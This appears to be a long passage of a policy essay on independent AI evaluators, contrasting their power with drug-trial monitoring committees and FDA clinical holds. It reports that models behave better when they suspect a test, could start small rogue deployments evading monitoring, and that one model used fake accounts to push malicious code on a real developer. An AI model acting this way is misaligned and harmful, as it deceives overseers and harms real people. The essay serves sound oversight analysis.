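The clearest disagreement came in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic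 had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR also had a more basic objection to Anthropic's focus on whether AI could fully automate research, which was that AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree well before then. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately establish this. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

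A headline like "evaluator agrees that risk is very low" would have been accurate but very misleading. The reasons matter more than the verdict here, because a company that reaches the right answer with a bad argument may reuse that argument for a more dangerous model.

Both reviews came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, with the first appearing about a month after it and the second about three months after. The gap was longer for METR's review of Anthropic's July models, which appeared in November. Critics can reasonably complain about such delays, but the delay also changed METR's answer on Opus 4.6. Some of the evidence that reassured METR in May existed only because Anthropic had already released the model.

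Suppose METR had written its May review before the release and had the power to block it. If the rules required Anthropic to show that the model was safe, the survey would not have been enough, and Anthropic would have had to delay the release. METR could then have run its own tests, which did not depend on a public release, and might well have cleared the model within weeks. If the rules had required METR to show that the model was dangerous, it would have had no grounds to object. In a published review, an evaluator can criticise the developer's argument and still accept its conclusion, but an evaluator with a veto has to either allow the release or block it.

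METR handled corrections well for both reports. It showed Anthropic its criticism, and Anthropic prepared a revised version of each report. For each report, METR then published one review of the original and another of the revision, and recommended that readers start with the first. Publishing both let outsiders see what was wrong and what the company planned to change. If METR had published only the second review, readers would not have seen the mistakes it had caught.

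### Four companies and a silent exit

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR tried to assess several developers at once. It asked whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected making one robust to become easier for agents within months.

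METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. METR made only minor changes in that week, to correct errors or add information.

The companies had a different kind of protection, because any of them could have withdrawn silently until it approved the use of its information. Readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left. A company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole. METR also knew, each time it pressed one of the four about an awkward finding, that the company could withdraw and leave it with nothing to publish.

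METR was unusually open about how its need for good relationships with the companies affected the report. That need influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and made it slower to challenge redactions. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so it left out several details that supported its main claims without telling readers. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

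METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Any careful author would cut a claim like that. But an evaluator who needs the company's goodwill may cut doubtful criticism more readily than doubtful praise, which would make the report too favorable to the company even if every sentence in it were true.

Avoiding comparisons is harder to defend. If one company monitors its agents much less carefully than the others, its customers and regulators would want to know, and the more careful companies would deserve credit. But METR probably could not have persuaded all four companies to join if it had planned to compare them publicly, and running the pilot without comparisons was better than not running it. METR stood by its conclusions, but wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future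 assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The pilots that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. Transluce has published the terms of its pilot, and Mowshowitz quotes terms from Apollo Research and OpenAI. OpenAI's general protocols for disputes, employees' statements and publication cover all the pilots. A dash in the table means no more specific term is listed.

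| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected models, training checkpoints and data, test results and monitoring systems (now in dispute) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A handful of models and their raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents | The internal workings of models |
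| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks | — |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
| Employees' statements | Apollo may publish them only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish the point independently | — | — | — |
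| Unreleased models | Access to selected ones | — | Access to at least one, but no publication of results about it | — |
| Escalation | — | — | To executives and then the board's Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee | — |

The most important entry for a dispute about a release is Transluce's restriction on unreleased models. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model that OpenAI was about to release, it could not publish the result until the public was already using the model. It could not warn people beforehand, even if it had plenty of evidence and OpenAI had ignored it.

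Transluce could still warn the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. This is quite close to the approach in medicine, where confidential advice goes to people who can act on it. But a drug trial's monitoring committee can also appeal to a regulator, whereas the final body Transluce can turn to under its agreement is part of OpenAI's own governance.

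Transluce negotiated a useful right that places little burden on OpenAI. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A developer that refused a reasonable request would have to expect the public to find out. Apollo Research calls similar provisions in its own agreement "meta-transparency" rights.

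The rule about employees' statements is more troublesome because the employees who disagree with OpenAI's official account are often the ones an evaluator most needs to hear. OpenAI is unlikely to confirm what they say, so Apollo would have to find a document or run a test that proved it. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since an employee's casual remark may be wrong or out of date and shouldn't appear in a report as the company's position. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

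Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also criticised the pilots, telling NPR that only two of the four groups really seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Von Arx argued that talking to employees helps evaluators find their own blind spots, which is hard if the company chooses the employees.

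OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves some credit because nobody forced it to do this, but he also thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce does not regard its access as "employee-like".

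### Apollo's complaint

Within three weeks of the announcement, one of the four evaluators publicly accused OpenAI of going back on it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training".

Apollo had planned to test four claims. The first was that training had not encouraged OpenAI's models to subvert human control. The others were that demanding tests did not bring out such behaviour, that the models had not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Records from one part of one model's training might help with the first claim. They could not show what other models had done during months of internal use, so a report based on them would leave most of Apollo's questions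 unanswered.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued. The assessment has two stages, and OpenAI may have planned to widen the initial access later. But in November OpenAI had listed several models, checkpoints, monitoring systems and kinds of record for the first stage alone. Nightingale's researchers judged the offered access too limited to assess the claims.

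Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. It may have accepted them hoping to get better terms later, and a public complaint is one of the few ways it has to press for them. Chen is probably right that Apollo wanted to influence the decision. An evaluator without binding power has to persuade somebody, and it would be odd to offer it publicity instead of a veto and then object when it used the publicity.

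This dispute is harder for outsiders to settle than AstraZeneca's, where NIAID was neutral enough to be believed and everyone agreed on what an efficacy figure meant. Here the evaluator and the developer disagree about what a private agreement covers, and no respected third party has said who is right. The argument would have been much shorter if the contract had included a published, dated list of the access promised.

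### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported the company's statement that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and it did not describe what each researcher had done.

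The researchers gave their account in an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three cases were quite different:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The letter's defence is that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
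- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning possible to monitor. He believed that senior people at OpenAI supported this, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

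They also denied leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing confidential information or the researchers' private affairs. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who breaks clear confidentiality rules, even if that person works on safety. But OpenAI has not said publicly which rules the researchers broke. According to Chan, Korbak wrote on X that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

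Korbak and colleagues feared that the dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. Nobody has measured whether that happened, and three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral judges of how the remaining staff feel. Their fear is still plausible, regardless of who was right. An employee who heard that a coworker had lost his job over his dealings with METR, but never learned exactly what he had done wrong, would probably say less to the next evaluator.

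Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and the November protocols partly do that. An employee on Apollo's approved list presumably has less to fear from talking to Apollo than Korbak had from talking to METR, but the list could discourage other employees from having even a harmless conversation.

A better rule would protect any employee who gives an embedded evaluator accurate information relevant to its assessment, with exceptions such as customers' data. The evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement, so the information would not become public. If the company thought an employee had abused this protection, the board's safety committee could review the case before any dismissal. Evaluators have asked companies not to retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, and the employees who help them need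 the same promise.

### The least an evaluator must be able to say

Even an evaluator that only gives advice needs a limited right to speak publicly. Its advice can stay confidential, but the developer should not be able to use the evaluator's name to mislead people. If a company announces that an outside organisation tested its model and found no serious problems, when the organisation did find some, the organisation should be free to correct the claim that day. It should also be able to say what access it had, and whether it finished the work or the company ended it early. This would prevent misleading summaries and stop evaluations from ending without the public knowing, while protecting the developer's secrets. The AstraZeneca board had roughly this much influence over what the company told the public, although it needed NIAID's help to use it.

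Under the middle position, in which the developer must answer the advice publicly, the evaluator must be able to publish its recommendation and main reasons before the release, without the developer's approval. This right must cover models the public cannot use yet, so Transluce's current terms would not be enough. Redactions can protect details, provided the evaluator may say what kind of evidence is missing and whether it would change a reader's mind. Only publicity makes a developer take an objection seriously under this position, so a developer that controls publication faces no real pressure.

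Publicity matters even when an evaluator can stop a release, because both the company and the evaluator could abuse that power if it were used in secret. The company could offer the evaluator better access in return for lifting a hold, or the evaluator could hold back a model for reasons it would be embarrassed to defend. Nobody outside would know whether a late model was on hold or unfinished.

The evaluator should announce every hold within a day or two and give the general reason for it, then later announce who lifted the hold and why. It could leave out the model's name if the developer had not announced the model. It need not publish its evidence immediately, because the hold applies whether or not the public is convinced. It should publish its full reasons once the developer has fixed the problem or overturned the hold on appeal.

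## Whether evaluators are right often enough to bind

The case for binding power depends partly on how often evaluators are right. A developer can ignore a mistaken objection if the evaluator only advises, but a mistaken veto keeps a good model from people who would have benefited from it. Even a hold that is announced promptly and explained clearly can be wrong. Medical researchers have studied the errors in their field's early decisions for decades, while AI evaluators have only begun to look for theirs.

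### Trials that stopped early for benefit

A monitoring committee is most likely to stop a trial for benefit when the drug looks better than it is, because a lucky run of patients can push the result over the stopping boundary. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, tried to measure this exaggeration by comparing 91 trials that were stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same 63 questions that were not.

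A trial's relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in trials that stopped early was 0.71 times the figure in the others. If the other trials showed that a drug cut the risk by 20%, a trial that stopped early would typically show a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials taken together found no significant benefit. The exaggeration was largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference once the analysis allowed for the number of events.

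Several statisticians objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), an exchange of letters in *JAMA*. Scott Berry and two colleagues argued that Bassler's team had sorted the trials by their results, which they compared to moving patients who did well into the treatment group afterwards and then concluding that the treatment worked. Steven Goodman and two others added that the errors roughly cancel out across all trials, so leaving out the stopped ones would itself create bias. These are good points, and 0.71 probably overstates the problem. But when Bassler's team compared the stopped trials with all the trials, including the stopped ones, the ratio was still 0.85.

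Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming agreed that trials stopped early tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefit, but wanted researchers to correct the estimate afterwards. They thought it would be unethical to keep giving patients a clearly inferior treatment for a life-threatening disease just to get a more precise estimate.

Whether a drug works matters more to the decision to stop its trial than exactly how well it works. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of drugs whose true effects they had set. About 47,000 of the trials crossed the boundary for stopping for benefit at a halfway check. In those trials, the true benefit was usually about two-thirds of the apparent one, but the drug was harmful in only 0.6%. These results depend on what eight doctors and pharmacists assumed about how often new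 drugs work. Still, they suggest that committees that stop trials for benefit often overestimate the effect but seldom recommend a harmful drug.

AI evaluators will exaggerate danger for the same reason. If an evaluator tests a model for twenty dangers and objects to its release because of the worst result, a second test will probably look milder even if the developer has changed nothing, so the developer shouldn't get full credit for the improvement. The same effect can make a model look too safe. A developer that releases whichever version scored best on safety should expect it to do somewhat worse in use.

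### Aducanumab

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, an antibody that removes the protein amyloid from the brain, because a planned futility analysis had predicted that neither would succeed. It then found that one of them might have succeeded. The trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had the same design and together enrolled almost 3,300 people with early Alzheimer's disease. The analysis used data up to December 2018 from 1,748 patients who had had time to complete 18 months of treatment.

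Seven months later, Biogen announced that a larger set of data supported the opposite conclusion in one trial. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than patients on the placebo on a scale of memory and daily functioning. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined about 2% more.

The prediction was wrong mainly because it pooled the two trials, on the assumption that the drug would work about equally well in both. ENGAGE's poor results therefore lowered the forecast for EMERGE. Biogen had also changed the dosing rules partway through, so later patients were more likely to get the full dose, and the early patients' results were a poor guide to theirs.

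Biogen's later data did not prove that aducanumab worked. In 2020 the FDA's outside advisers overwhelmingly rejected the argument that the EMERGE trial was strong evidence of a benefit. The FDA approved the drug the next year because it removed amyloid, and in 2024 Biogen abandoned both the drug and the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Stopping early was still a mistake, because it left two incomplete trials that disagreed. Nobody had raised an urgent safety concern, so Biogen could have spent a few weeks checking each trial separately before deciding.

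Nobody forced Biogen to stop, either. It believed a finding of futility that it should have questioned, and Argos made the opposite mistake. An advisory system lets a sponsor reject a bad forecast, but that only helps if the sponsor can recognise one.

### Binding and non-binding futility rules

Statisticians call a futility rule "binding" if the trial's calculations assume that the sponsor will always obey it. A binding rule in this sense does not give the committee any power over the sponsor.

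If a trial counts a drug as effective when its final z-score is above 1.96, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. Ending the trial for futility if the z-score is below 1 at the halfway point lowers that chance to about 2.0%, because it stops the few useless drugs that would have started badly and then passed through late good luck.

If the rule is binding, the statistician can lower the final pass mark to about 1.85, which brings the chance of a false success back up to 2.5% and makes it easier for a good drug to pass. But if the sponsor then ignores the rule and continues a trial that should have ended, the chance of a false success rises to about 3.2%.

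With a non-binding rule, the statistician leaves the pass mark at 1.96. The sponsor can then ignore the rule without raising the chance of a false success above 2.5%, though a good drug is slightly more likely to fail than under a binding rule.

AI developers could make the same mistake as a sponsor that breaks a binding rule. If a developer relaxes its own checks because it counts an outside review as a safeguard, it has to obey the review. Otherwise, its claim that the model is safe relies on a protection that does not exist. A developer that wants to be free to ignore its evaluator should show that the model is safe enough without the evaluator's review.

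### What an objection is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how an evaluator's accuracy affects the case for a veto. Suppose 5% of the models that developers want to release are unsafe, and an evaluator flags 80% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 40 of the 50 unsafe ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A flagged model is therefore unsafe only about 30% of the time, because safe models far outnumber unsafe ones.

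Suppose also that releasing an unsafe model does society 100 units of harm and releasing a safe one brings it 10 units of benefit. Releasing a flagged model then has an expected harm of 29.6 and an expected benefit of 7.0, so society should withhold it. A developer that gets the whole benefit but bears only 20% of the harm would expect to lose 5.9 and gain 7.0, so it would release the model.

A less accurate evaluator might flag 60% of unsafe models and 30% of safe ones.

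| | More accurate evaluator | Less accurate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models flagged, out of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Safe models flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 285 |
| Chance that a flagged model is unsafe | 29.6% | 9.5% |
| Expected harm from releasing a flagged model | 29.6 | 9.5 |
| Expected gain from releasing it | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Developer's share of the harm, at 20% | 5.9 | 1.9 |

A veto for the more accurate evaluator is clearly worthwhile, while a veto for the less accurate one gains almost nothing.

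Like a veto, a duty to answer the evaluator in public could change the developer's decision. With the more accurate evaluator, the developer would choose to hold a flagged model if it bore more than about 24% of the harm. If publicity drove away enough customers to raise its share that far, the duty would work as well as a veto. With the less accurate evaluator, the developer's share would have to reach 95%.

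In this example, society should hold a model if the chance that it is unsafe is above 9%, but a developer that bears 20% of the harm will hold it only if the chance is above 33%. A veto helps only between those two figures, because below 9% the model should be released and above 33% the developer would hold it anyway.

This means an evaluator that can only advise may do more good by objecting less often. Suppose it flagged only the clearest cases, catching 40% of unsafe models but just 1% of safe ones. A flagged model would then be unsafe 68% of the time, and the developer would hold it back without being forced to. But the evaluator would miss 30 of the 50 unsafe models instead of 10.

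The example simplifies in several ways. It assumes every unsafe model does the same harm, although one that flatters its users is far less dangerous than one that helps someone start an epidemic. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, even the less accurate evaluator's objection would easily justify a veto. The example also treats a held model as lost for good, although the developer would normally fix it. It assumes that the developer receives the whole gain, although customers receive much of it, and that the developer has no information except the evaluator's flag. It ignores rivals that might release a similar model anyway, and developers that might train their models to pass the test.

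Nobody knows the real figures, which is the biggest gap in this analysis. If only 1% of models were unsafe, 7.5% of the models flagged by the more accurate evaluator would be unsafe, and a veto would do slightly more harm than good. People may disagree about a veto only because they have different guesses about how many models are unsafe.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators catch fewer unsafe models if the models behave better in tests than in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Models are also getting better at solving hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves evaluators less to read. In the accompanying technical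 report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave normally, so suspicion alone does not invalidate the result. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. An outsider cannot tell from the 43% figure how far to discount the favourable results.

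A small experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added an opening sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

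If those rates are roughly right, they would greatly affect an evaluator's accuracy. An evaluator that ran the task ten times would have a 98% chance of seeing the model cheat at least once if it cheated 34% of the time, but only a 52% chance if it cheated 7% of the time. At the lower rate, the evaluator would need nearly 60 runs to reach 98%. If a model never cheated when it recognised a test, extra runs would not help.

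People also make mistakes when they judge the results. Fable 5.2 looked so honest at first that peralice suspected the few cases of cheating marked by the automatic grader were false positives, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no model could have solved it, and the model's attempts to cheat set off a security alert. AISI treats its figures for cheating as minimums because its monitor can miss some cases.

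Running more benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, adds limited evidence because their results overlap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. A model that passes all eight benchmarks has therefore passed fewer than eight independent checks.

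Developers acknowledge many of the limits of safety tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets out the shortcomings of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Tests too weak to support a veto would also be too weak to support a developer's confident claim that a model is safe.

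### One incident, two explanations

Evaluators can agree on what a model did but disagree about what it means. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had a real internet connection, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

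AISI's researchers rebuilt the situation in a simulation to test an argument a developer could make, that the model thought everyone involved was simulated and so the incident showed little about how it would treat real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did often reason that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning treats the test as a simulation.

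XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is that training improved the models, and the other is that they recognised the test. The same test results would be a reason to release a newer model under the first explanation and to hold it under the second. If AISI had a veto, its interpretation would prevail even if Anthropic's was just as well supported.

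Evaluators should therefore have more power to block a release on some findings than on others. METR bypassed Anthropic's monitoring of its agents by changing one setting, and the company could repeat the test and see the flaw for itself. Few findings of that kind will be false alarms. A judgement that a model is secretly hiding its intentions could easily be wrong, and a second evaluator might not share it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what a safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. An evaluator that wants to block a release should have to answer both questions in writing.

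### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

A veto also needs an agreed level of risk above which the evaluator may use it. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its November release. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It based this judgment on limited access and some information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's text.

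But someone would have to define "unlikely" before using such an answer to decide whether to veto a release. One reader might take it to mean a 5% chance and another a 25% chance. If that were the chance that a model was unsafe, the invented example would favour releasing the model at 5% and holding it at 25%. People also disagree about how dangerous the ability in METR's answer would be.

A clinical trial's plan usually settles such questions by setting numerical boundaries in advance. Developers, evaluators and governments have not agreed on an equivalent for AI, which is one reason Cotra wants evaluators to publish evidence before anyone talks of audits. Even when a company sets its own threshold, reviewers can be unsure whether a model has crossed it, as happened with Anthropic's July models. Until there is a common threshold, the contract between a developer and an evaluator should specify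 one, such as a demonstrated way around a safeguard that the developer relies on.

Evaluators can also be wrong because a developer misleads them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally impossible for now, and place the best current practice at the lowest. At that level, an evaluator with a veto could still clear a dangerous model because the developer had hidden the evidence. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. An objection should likewise lapse or be retested once the developer has replaced the version that failed.

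### When the evaluator is wrong

If an evaluator wrongly clears an unsafe model, the power to veto or hold the release doesn't help, because the evaluator won't use it. If the evaluator wrongly objects to a safe model, a veto can lose the whole value of the release, while a short hold for more testing only delays it.

Suppose that in the invented example, holding a safe model for a month loses a tenth of the gain from releasing it. The evaluator then runs a second test, which is as accurate as the first but makes its mistakes independently, and blocks only the models that fail both.

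| Results per 1,000 models | More accurate evaluator | Less accurate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models blocked by a veto after one test | 95 | 285 |
| Safe models blocked after a hold and a second test | about 10 | about 86 |
| Unsafe models released because they passed the second test | 8 | 12 |
| Net benefit of the veto, compared with releasing every flagged model | 3,050 | 150 |
| Net benefit of the hold and second test | about 3,020 | about 750 |

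The veto is better by about 1% with the more accurate evaluator, but with the less accurate one the hold is worth about five times as much as the veto and avoids most of the waste. Nobody yet knows which of the two AI evaluators resemble, so the hold is the better choice.

The result depends on the second test differing from the first. If both made the same mistakes, the same models would fail again, and the outcome would match that of a veto. The evaluator should therefore use new tasks, and preferably ask another organisation to run some of them. This could be quick for some question-and-answer benchmarks, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions can stand in for the whole set.

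A second failure might also persuade the developer not to release the model. In the example, a model that failed both of the more accurate evaluator's tests would be unsafe 77% of the time, and a developer that bore 20% of the harm would choose not to release it. A model that failed both of the less accurate evaluator's tests would be unsafe only 17% of the time. Holding it would still be better for society, but the developer would release it as soon as the hold expired. This is another reason to let a board, regulator or court extend the hold.

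The case for a hold is stronger when a mistaken release would be catastrophic or impossible to reverse, such as when the developer publishes the model's parameters. In the example, setting the harm from a mistaken release at 1,000 would justify holding any model with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe. Passing one extra test after a failure would not bring the risk below that, even with the more accurate evaluator, so the model should stay on hold until the developer has fixed the specific fault or shown that the first result was an error.

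Holds would also help show how accurate evaluators are. If an evaluator permanently blocks a model, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. If the developer releases the model after a hold, its record in use is some evidence of whether the objection was justified, though a rare danger might take years to appear.

Testing the evaluators would be faster. Developers could give them a mix of ordinary models and models trained to have a known flaw, without revealing which were which. Counting the flaws they caught and the sound models they flagged would replace the example's invented percentages with measured ones, at least for flaws that developers know how to create. An evaluator with good results could then be allowed to impose longer holds, and one that often flagged sound models should have to get a second opinion before delaying a release.

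## What law stands behind the evaluator

An evaluator can hold a release only if a contract or a law gives it the power. The committees that monitor clinical trials can't stop the sponsors they advise, but other bodies can. In the United States, the FDA can suspend a trial, an ethics board can withdraw its approval of the trial, and a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

### The clinical hold

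Before a company tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA an application that describes the drug, the planned trial and the doctors who will run it. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA issues a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. During a suspension, doctors may not give the drug to new patients, and they should take current patients off it unless the FDA decides that stopping would be less safe.

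The regulations, which the US government publishes online in the eCFR, allow the FDA to hold an early trial if patients face "an unreasonable and significant risk", if the doctors are unqualified or their briefing is misleading, or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. The FDA can also hold a later trial if its design clearly cannot answer the trial's question.

The FDA can stop a drug trial because information is missing, without proving that the drug is dangerous, since the sponsor has to provide the evidence. This rule is a legal precedent for holding an AI release until the developer supplies enough evidence.

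The FDA also has duties when it imposes a hold. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, it first tries to settle the problem with the sponsor. It can order the hold by telephone, but it must briefly give its reasons for the hold and send a written explanation within 30 days. Once the sponsor has fully answered the objections and asked for the hold to end, the agency has 30 days to lift it or give reasons for keeping it. If the FDA misses that deadline, the sponsor still cannot restart the trial. The sponsor can appeal and suggest that the agency consult outside experts.

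Unless the FDA orders a clinical hold, its comments on a trial are "solely advisory" under the regulations, and the sponsor doesn't have to answer them. Sponsors usually take the comments seriously anyway, since the officials who make them can also recommend a hold.

### Ethics boards and approval before sale

An ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board, must approve a trial before it starts. FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting* explains that a board can later suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or if the trial has caused unexpected serious harm. The board must promptly report the decision and its reasons to the investigator, the institution and the FDA. eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* gives boards the same power under the general US rules on human research.

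Boards seldom see results that compare the two groups of patients, so they depend on others to spot many dangers. A monitoring committee does see those results, and if its advice reaches a board, it informs people who have the power to stop the trial.

The third power, approval of new drugs, probably influences companies the most. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company must show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective and get the agency's approval before selling it. A company that ignores a warning can therefore expect to explain itself to the officials who decide whether it can sell the drug. AI developers in the United States don't need comparable approval before selling a model.

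### When a committee is compulsory

US regulations require a monitoring committee only for trials that test emergency treatments on people who cannot consent. When a patient's heart has stopped, for example, there may be no time to find a relative to consent for them. Researchers may still enrol such patients if they meet several conditions, one of which is having an independent committee oversee the trial.

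According to FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), the FDA cannot waive this requirement, although the sponsor may use an existing committee instead of creating one. If the sponsor has no committee, the FDA can put the trial on hold. The law makes the committee compulsory and relies on the FDA to enforce that, but it does not make the committee's advice binding.

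In its 2024 draft, the FDA "strongly recommends" a committee for other trials in which patients might die or suffer serious harm. The narrow legal duty to have independent oversight applies where patients have not agreed to the risk, and most of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt have not agreed to it either. That is a reason to require an outside evaluator for the most capable models, even if its advice is not binding.

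### Do advisory committees depend on other people's power?

Nobody has compared monitoring committees that are backed by a regulator with committees that aren't, because a regulator oversees nearly every drug trial. The known disputes are consistent with the idea that the regulator matters. When the committee for Pfizer's torcetrapib trial reported extra deaths, Pfizer stopped the trial the same day. If it had kept giving patients the drug, it would have risked a clinical hold and had little hope of approval. Argos's committee found that the company's trial was unlikely to show a benefit, but found no serious safety problem. Argos therefore had much less to fear from the FDA, and it continued the trial.

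The FDA could in theory have acted against Argos too, since it can end a late-stage trial when there is convincing evidence that a drug doesn't work. But Argos said the agency supported its plan. Argos ignored its advisers' advice, and no one with binding power wanted to enforce it.

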